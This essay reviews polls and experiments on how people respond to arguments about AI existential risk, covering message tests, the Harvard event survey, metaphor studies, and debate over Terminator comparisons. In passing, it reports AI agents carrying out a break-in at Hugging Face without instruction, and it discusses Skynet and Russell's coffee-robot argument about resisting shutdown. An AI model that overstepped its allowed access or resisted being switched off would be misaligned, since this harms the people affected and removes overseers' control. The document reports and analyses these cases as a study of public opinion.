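In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. It asked for paragraphs, and for slogans of at most 25 words, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. Some entrants used old fables. One said that telling a company to serve its shareholders was like making a wish on the monkey's paw, and another suggested using the story of King Midas.

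The competition attracted more than 800 entries. With help from 29 volunteers, the organisers picked out roughly the best tenth, fact-checked them and published them in random order. When a reader asked for a ranking by effectiveness, one organiser replied that they did not have enough data to rank the 80 or so winners accurately, and that the best argument depends on the audience and the point being made.

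The winners are therefore the arguments that the volunteers and organisers expected to persuade people, not necessarily ones that have. One critic also complained that the contest rewarded arguments for being convincing instead of true, and paid for only one side of the case. The rules excluded misleading entries and made soundness a criterion, but an entry arguing that the danger is small could not win a prize.

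### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four 2024 polls of the American public, with about 570 respondents, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or take away most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

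In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24 percent. This small change may be due to chance. If each of the 175 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 7 percent of the time.

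In the first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, although many of those who became less worried said they found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers had listed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. They think the counterarguments caused the earlier fall, which is plausible, but they did not randomly assign who saw them. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, to test whether people were responding to the content of the objection or only to its presence.

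One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at changing their estimates of the risk, so "compelling" ratings seem to measure something other than whether people believe the conclusion. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

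The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, so some of the changes in these polls are likely to be noise from the form. Those who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave lower initial estimates.

AI Impacts also ranked the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates. The top three concerned familiar human processes getting out of control: people with conflicting values gaining far more power, people getting hold of catastrophic tools, and change coming too fast. The "second species" argument, the closest of the eleven to the alien comparison, ranked below them. The argument from expert opinion came last. A reader suggested that this was because the text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5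 percent, so somebody who started at 24 percent might reasonably have lowered their estimate.

This ranking is too unreliable to plan a campaign around, and the researchers themselves called the polls "small and scrappy". Dividing 500 people among eleven arguments leaves about 45 for each, so 20 percent is nine people. The standard error, which measures how much a result tends to vary by chance between samples, is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 45, or about 6 percentage points. Even if all eleven arguments worked equally well, chance would on average put the highest result about 19 points above the lowest, for example with 30 percent of readers moving up against 11 percent.

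### An evening at Harvard

People at a talk spend much longer with an argument than people reading a paragraph in a poll. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares presented the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

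About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

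| Had heard or read about the arguments before | Attendees | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, since people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. The fall among experts amounts to only two people. The researchers asked about prior familiarity after the talk, so some attendees may have rated their earlier knowledge lower because they had just heard things they did not know.

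A larger problem is that the study had no control group. Everyone heard the talk, so nobody can tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway on seeing the same question twice in an hour, or how many changed them because they felt they were expected to. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces that social pressure but doesn't remove it. Both researchers also took part in the event, one as the speaker and the other as the moderator. Soares has an obvious interest in the result. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a repeat by people with no stake in the book would be more convincing.

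The audience was also not representative of the public, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Attendees had chosen to go to an evening talk about AI possibly killing everyone, and 93 percent already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Attendees, especially newcomers, became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares took as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour with a confident speaker might have the same effect whether or not he was right.

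The evening was in one respect a harder test than AI Impacts' main poll, because the audience heard objections. They still became more worried on average, but they had heard Soares answer the objections, whereas the people in AI Impacts' first round saw counterarguments with no reply.

### Headlines with a control group

The largest experiments come from political science. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three of them, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions, or to read nothing. Each group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ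 between groups in content but not in tone.

People who read the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than people who read nothing. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Because participants were randomly assigned, the headlines very likely caused it. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points, proportionally about half as large. That difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

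The quarter-point effect is modest, but it came from reading only five headlines. The researchers measured it immediately afterwards, and all five headlines were alarming, whereas a newspaper reader sees such headlines mixed with other news.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now, as critics often complain. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the third experiment did not reproduce this. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

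### A warning and a choice of words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like wording, such as "ChatGPT says", affects what people think about AI. They prepared seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about language models, and another set about the systems that recommend films and products, then rewrote each set both with and without human-like wording. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

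Before and after reading these articles, the 718 participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The researchers compared how answers changed under the two wordings on 13 measures. With both kinds of AI combined, the results favoured no meaningful difference between the wordings on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

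Another 97 people read a packet of warnings, including a comparison of AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers included this group to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, and it did. Readers' opinion of AI's effect on society became less favourable (a Bayes factor of about 147,000), and their confidence in safety testing fell (about 37). A Bayes factor here measures how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they did not.

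These Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size, so a very small shift can have a huge one if nearly everyone makes it. The result for the fear of losing control, the question closest to catastrophic risk, was inconclusive. The evidence favoured little or no change in views on whether AI would replace workers.

Like the Harvard study, this part of the experiment compared people's answers only with their own earlier answers. The result on safety testing is also harder to interpret because the researchers used different questions before and after, and gave them to everyone in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

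People who had read the warnings also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot in their own words. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7, which most statisticians would call weak.

Readers therefore appear to respond more to what a text claims than to whether its verbs make the machine sound like a person. We can't infer from this how they would respond to an explicit comparison with aliens, because an alien landing is the whole content of the message and is harder to overlook than an occasional "thinks". The researchers add that years of exposure to human-like wording could have an effect that can't be seen in one session.

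### People who work on AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then randomly assigned each person one of four readings and asked again.

One reading was an excerpt from an essay by Russell about alignment. The full essay uses the analogies of the genie and King Midas. Another was a warning from 2000 by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which focused on technologies other than AI. A third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast of rapid progress in AI. The last, included for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction.

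Experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field found that neither this change nor the differences between the texts were statistically significant. The experts rated Russell's excerpt as the most plausible of the four. Aschenbrenner's approach seems to have annoyed some readers. One objected to extrapolating from a graph and said that if this worked, he would be rich from the stock market. Another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

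Only 87 of the 111 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a real effect. About 10 percent of the people he emailed took part, and those with no interest in the subject may have ignored the email.

Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. In his survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the general idea behind Russell's argument about the off switch, that very different goals can call for the same means. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

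The experts' reactions also don't quite match the Harvard results, where the people who knew least about the arguments changed their views the most. Most of Field's experts knew little about the arguments either, yet reading a text hardly changed their views. Perhaps a short text is less persuasive than an hour with a speaker, or perhaps people who work with these systems every day already have a firm view of what they are. Field found that beliefs clustered. Experts who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could simply turn it off and that the talk of catastrophe was overblown. Someone with those beliefs is unlikely to accept the alien comparison, which assumes that AI is more than a tool.

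### Dangerous people or dangerous machines

AI Impacts' respondents seemed to find dangerous people more worrying than a dangerous new species. The ranking is too unreliable to prove this, but a larger test of messages gave a similar result.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn at random from 18. Each person saw 15 sets and picked the messages they found most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a form of misuse, did moderately well. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

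The researchers suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate growth that keeps accelerating, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These are reasonable guesses from research on other subjects, but the researchers did not examine them in the message test. If the third is correct, it supports using analogies, since comparing AI to a genie or a rocket is meant to connect it to something the audience knows.

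This method measures which messages people prefer. It can't show whether a message changed anyone's beliefs or behavior, and AI Impacts' music argument illustrates that preference and persuasion can differ. A message ranked the least compelling of 18 can also still do some good, because one of them has to rank last. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern about existential risk, even though their readers cared more about present harms.

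More recent focus groups suggest that a real incident persuaded people whom warnings had not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises a consultancy's focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

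Before the second round, the details of the break-in at Hugging Face became public. The consultants replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. They report that participants no longer found catastrophic risks implausible. Most had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They also began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and other science fiction, though the new script had already mentioned Hollywood.

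This evidence is suggestive but weak. Engagious does not give the number of participants, there was no control group, and the consultants changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, they replaced the claim that AI makes people stupider, which users did not accept about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising. They were looking for a message in favour of safety rules. The optimistic script they tested against it did badly, but a real opponent might have written a better one.

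If the finding holds up, an account of the break-in can persuade listeners of more than it establishes, leading them to believe in a takeover that the agents showed no sign of attempting. A careful speaker would argue for the danger of a takeover separately.

The consultants also found that belief in catastrophe may matter less to policy support than campaigners assume. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, such as compulsory incident reporting and a way to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

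### Tests of the analogies themselves

Analogies can affect opinions on subjects other than AI. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments in which people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city favoured rehabilitation more than those who thought of it as a beast preying on the city. The effect is disputed, since a Dutch team repeated one of the experiments in 2014 and found no sign of it.

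No published randomised experiment seems to have compared the three analogies in this debate with one another, or any of them with the same argument in plain words. The nearest is a pilot by Noah Wilson, who was trying to find out how to talk to ordinary people about AI risk. He randomly gave 100 Americans one of four short texts, 20 of them friends and relatives and the rest paid volunteers from a survey website:

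- a summary of experts' concerns;
- an explanation of how AI takes goals literally, which mentioned the genie, King Midas and the boat-racing program;
- an analogy from Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or a schemer;
- a story about people gradually losing control of AI.

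After about three minutes of reading, 79 percent of readers said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. For the analogy of the eight-year-old, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned. The average score for increased concern was highest for the story about gradual loss of control (1.88) and lowest for the text with the genie and Midas (1.24).

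Wilson accepts that these differences could be due to chance. He would have needed about 215 readers, instead of 100, to have an 80 percent probability of detecting differences of the size he saw. The texts also differed in more than whether they used an analogy. The genie text also had to explain rational agents and instrumental goals, which may have made it duller than a story.

He was more confident that short texts can change minds, but the pilot is poor evidence of that too. He asked people afterwards whether the reading had changed their views, but did not measure those views beforehand. People tend to say yes to this question, particularly when a relative asks it. AI Impacts asked for an estimate before and after, and found that about two-thirds of people did not change theirs.

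A proper test would be quite easy to design, but it would need many participants. Researchers could write four versions of one message, all with the same length and conclusion. Three would each use a different comparison, and the fourth would use none. A fifth group would read about something else. Suppose the plain version leads 20 percent of readers to raise their estimates and the alien version leads 25 percent to do so. The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, or 5,500 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. The researchers behind most of these studies could not have afforded that many, but Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment alone.

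The researchers should also ask people what they took the comparison to mean. A reader might become more worried because they misunderstood the alien story and now think AI systems hate humans. A test that only counted how many people became more concerned would record this as a success.

### How long the effects last

Almost all of these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the message. Kestin and Soares gave their second survey at the end of the event, and Field lists the lack of a later follow-up as a limitation of his study.

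One exception is Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an older online experiment. It compared several essays on AI risk, including one by the blog's author, and found that about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade people with a long essay, but people who agree to read one and answer questions about it a month later are probably more interested than most. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when people had much less direct experience of AI.

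One essay lost an unusually large share of its effect over the month, although the author warned against making too much of such differences. If analogies also fade at different rates, the version that is most persuasive at first might not be the one people still believe a month later.

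## What pictures of AI the public already holds

People who hear AI compared to an alien arrival probably already picture it as something else. If they picture a killer robot from a film, the comparison may confirm what they believe. If they think of AI as a better search engine, they may find the comparison silly and forget it. If they have no firm picture, the comparison may give them one. Speakers therefore benefit from knowing which pictures are common.

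### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* surveyed 12,933 Americans through the website Prolific, about 1,000 in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. The survey asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and had participants complete a sentence beginning "AI is like", telling them that accuracy did not matter. To catch people who had asked a chatbot, the study discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. The final set contained 11,790 answers.

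A program sorted the answers into 50 groups by similarity of meaning, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20. About a tenth of the answers fit none of the groups. The table lists the five largest groups and some smaller ones that relate to the warnings about AI.

| What people compared AI to | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | A calculator |
| A brain | 10% | An external brain that helps to solve problems |
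| A search engine | 9% | Google pretending to be a human |
| An assistant | 8% | A personal assistant who sometimes makes mistakes |
| A robot | 8% | The Terminator |
| A genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | Aladdin's genie |
| An animal | 2% | A tame wolf that could be dangerous |
| An unexplored place | 2% | Outer space |
| A character from folklore | 1% | A fairy godmother |
| A thief | 0.5% | A grave robber |

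None of the 20 groups is about aliens. People who mentioned outer space were thinking of how much remains to be discovered there. No group is about failed first attempts either, although one person described AI as a runaway train that might crash into our towns. A few people may have mentioned aliens or exploding rockets in answers that the researchers sorted elsewhere or not at all, but neither comparison can have been common, so both will be new to most listeners.

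The 4 percent includes genies, along with wizards and fortune tellers. One participant gave almost exactly Wiener's warning, that the genie does what it is told whatever the consequences. But people in this group mostly wrote about abilities that seemed magical. An audience that hears "AI is like a genie" may take it as praise unless the speaker also explains how the wish goes wrong.

Participants also repeated the dispute over Cotra's chimpanzee without having heard of it. Some compared AI to a dog that learns tricks for rewards, while others compared it to a tame wolf or a gentle dog that might suddenly bite.

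### A warmer and more human picture

The researchers also measured how human-like each answer was, using a language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about AI better than "it". Comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". They scored warmth and competence by how close each answer was in meaning to long lists of words associated with those qualities.

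Human-like answers became 34 percent more common over the period. Average warmth rose by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The share who compared AI to a genie showed no clear trend.

Every group except the thieves scored as warm on average, but these scores are rough. For example, the software rated the complaint "It grinds my gears" as warm. Such errors may matter little across thousands of answers, but they make the scores for small groups less reliable.

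A friendly picture of AI could make the alien comparison harder to accept, but it could also make it easier. People who already think of AI as somebody only have to imagine it with bad intentions, while people who think of it as a calculator must first accept that it could have intentions at all.

The comparisons people chose for AI varied by gender, race and age. Women and non-binary people more often chose robots and genies, while men more often chose teachers, search engines and computers. People of colour more often chose genies and gods, and white participants more often chose search engines. People over 38 were more likely to compare AI to a friend, and younger people to a genie, a child or an animal.

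Women trusted AI less than men did. To the researchers' surprise, older people trusted it more than younger people, and people of colour trusted it more than white people. "Older" here mostly means middle-aged, because people aged 65 and over made up less than 3 percent of each month's sample, compared with more than a fifth of American adults.

The comparisons people chose were also related to how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to rely on it. Demographic details and the number of AI tools people used accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups raised this to 15 percent, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21 percent. Other things being equal, people who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more. Those who compared it to a thief trusted it less, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

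Choosing a genie had no clear link with trust. People who chose it were slightly less willing to use AI, but the researchers tested 20 groups against two attitudes, so a couple of weak links could easily be due to chance.

The study's larger limit for anyone interested in warnings is that it covered how people think AI works, not what they think it might do. Someone terrified of AI could still have answered "a calculator". The study also ended in August 2024, before most people had heard of AI agents.

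### Fears in people's own words

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 1,452 British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024, also through Prolific. It asked them to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", and gave them no options to choose from. A language model sorted the answers, people checked the sorting, and the researchers weighted the results to match the British population.

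Respondents named climate change most often (58 percent), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent), pandemics (37 percent) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25 percent). Only 9 percent named AI or robots. Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which also let people answer freely, found about 7 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the Netherlands.

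People choose AI more often when they see it on a list. In 2023 the polling company YouGov let British adults pick up to three causes of extinction from a list, and about 17 percent picked AI or robots. The percentage for AI was lower in the 2024 survey, even though nearly everyone there wrote down three causes, while most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only two. The extra answers should have raised the percentages in the 2024 survey, and the figure for climate change was indeed higher, at 58 percent compared with 38 percent in YouGov's poll.

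Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, but then find the danger plausible. Alternatively, they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. In the first case, a vivid comparison could help by bringing the danger to mind. In the second, it might help more if a respected person said plainly that they were worried.

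The survey counted which dangers people named, not how likely they thought each one was. The limit of three answers also affects the results. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, but this may be because fewer of them used an answer on climate change. An answer of "AI" could mean a machine that escapes control or a terrorist who uses AI.

### Bad people or machines out of control

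Two American polls from September 2026 separated those two worries. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52 percent of adults surveyed across the country said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

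CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, carried out from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

Misuse is therefore the more common worry, but many people also worry about agents. Quinnipiac made respondents choose one, so the 52 percent who chose misuse include people who also fear agents. In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

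Neither poll asked about the danger in most of the old fables, in which a well-meaning person gives an order that goes wrong. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory did not want to harm anyone, and his machine did not act on its own. A speaker can expect most of the audience to agree already that malicious orders are dangerous, but may have to explain from the beginning how well-meant ones can cause harm.

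How worried people appear depends heavily on how a question is worded. People can easily agree that something "could potentially" threaten survival. An October poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos instead asked whether various risks were high. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent for the loss of many jobs. The hacking question did not specify whether a criminal would be directing the AI, so after the break-in at Hugging Face, some respondents may have been thinking of agents that nobody had told to attack.

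*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the research centre AP-NORC in which eight in ten Americans thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and somebody who mainly distrusts AI companies could also want "human control", so the poll doesn't show that loss of control is the main fear.

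Worry about AI also differs by party, at least on some questions. In a poll for the Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the October poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. CBS News, however, found that views did not closely follow party or age.

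All these polls came after a summer of news about runaway agents, which may have raised concern. But the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53 percent, had barely changed since its March poll. People may have concluded that agents are dangerous to the world without expecting to encounter one themselves.

### Whether to mention the Terminator

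Many people's picture of dangerous AI comes from films. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *Terminator* when he talked to reporters about the AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). He described it as a film in which robots came back and killed everybody, and said people relate to that. But his greatest worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

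Drezner explains in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that films come up so often because people judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come to mind most easily, and history has hardly any examples of a new technology that threatened to end the world. Experts do the same. Ian Hogarth, an investor who warned about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times, referred to *Jurassic Park*.

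Critics of the warnings use the same fact to dismiss them. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) argued that science fiction had led many people to associate AI with deadly machines, and that such fears underlie much of the public's worry. The article's own evidence doesn't fit this very well. It cites a 2022 survey in which 52 percent of respondents picked "AI taking over the world" as the least important worry, while only 5 percent picked job losses. It also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks people are afraid of any technology that could change society fundamentally, such as nuclear energy, which would explain the fear without films. Even if the fear did come from films, the danger could still be real.

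People who warn about AI have mostly tried to distance themselves from science fiction films. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories about robots who hate humanity, and a time traveller who fights them, had damaged work on AI risk because listeners find such stories ridiculous. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with a picture of the Terminator.

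A writer called skluug thinks it is a mistake to deny that AI risk is like *Terminator*. People who ask about the resemblance want to know whether machines might really wipe out humanity, and somebody who believes they might should say yes. The film and the real warning share two ideas: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. A speaker who denies the resemblance and then describes machines killing everyone will leave the audience confused or suspicious.

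The usual objection to the comparison is that a real AI would not hate people. skluug replies that Skynet, the military computer network in the Terminator films, doesn't either. In the first film it decides that all humans are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to switch it off. The second film's version is close to Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off.

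The films are less accurate about the war that follows. Humans and machines fight on fairly equal terms, because there would be no story if humans had no chance. skluug accepts this and says that the real danger would be "worse than Terminator". An audience that imagines soldiers shooting at metal skeletons may conclude that people could fight back, which contradicts the one-try argument. The films also leave out slower ways of losing control that involve no fighting.

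In discussing whether films would help persuade people, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of asteroid risk. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both released in 1998, drew attention to the danger at about the time that work on tracking asteroids gained political support. But the films may have mattered less than the comet that hit Jupiter four years earlier, in view of the world's telescopes. Ord was not optimistic that other causes could repeat this success.

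Neither side tests its claims about audiences, so both are guessing. The metaphor study gives some support to each. Robots were among the most common comparisons, so the picture is familiar. But people who know robots from films don't necessarily fear them. One participant thought of Wall-E, the lovable Pixar robot who tries very hard to do the right thing.

### What surveys cannot show

People who compared AI to a friend or a teacher tended to trust it more, but this does not mean that calling AI a teacher makes people trust it. People who already trust AI may choose flattering comparisons, or good experiences with a chatbot may lead to both. The researchers asked each person only once, so they could not tell which came first. They also asked for the metaphor before asking about trust, so thinking of a thief or a god may have influenced people's later answers.

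Comparisons can change some beliefs. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in a randomised experiment with short videos, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. However, the videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, not as a danger.

A randomised test of the analogies would also have to record each person's existing picture of AI first, to show whether a warning confirms that picture, replaces it or has no effect on it. Researchers could ask people to complete "AI is like" before they read the warning and again a month later. If people who first wrote "a calculator" gave the same answer again, the analogy probably had no effect on their picture.
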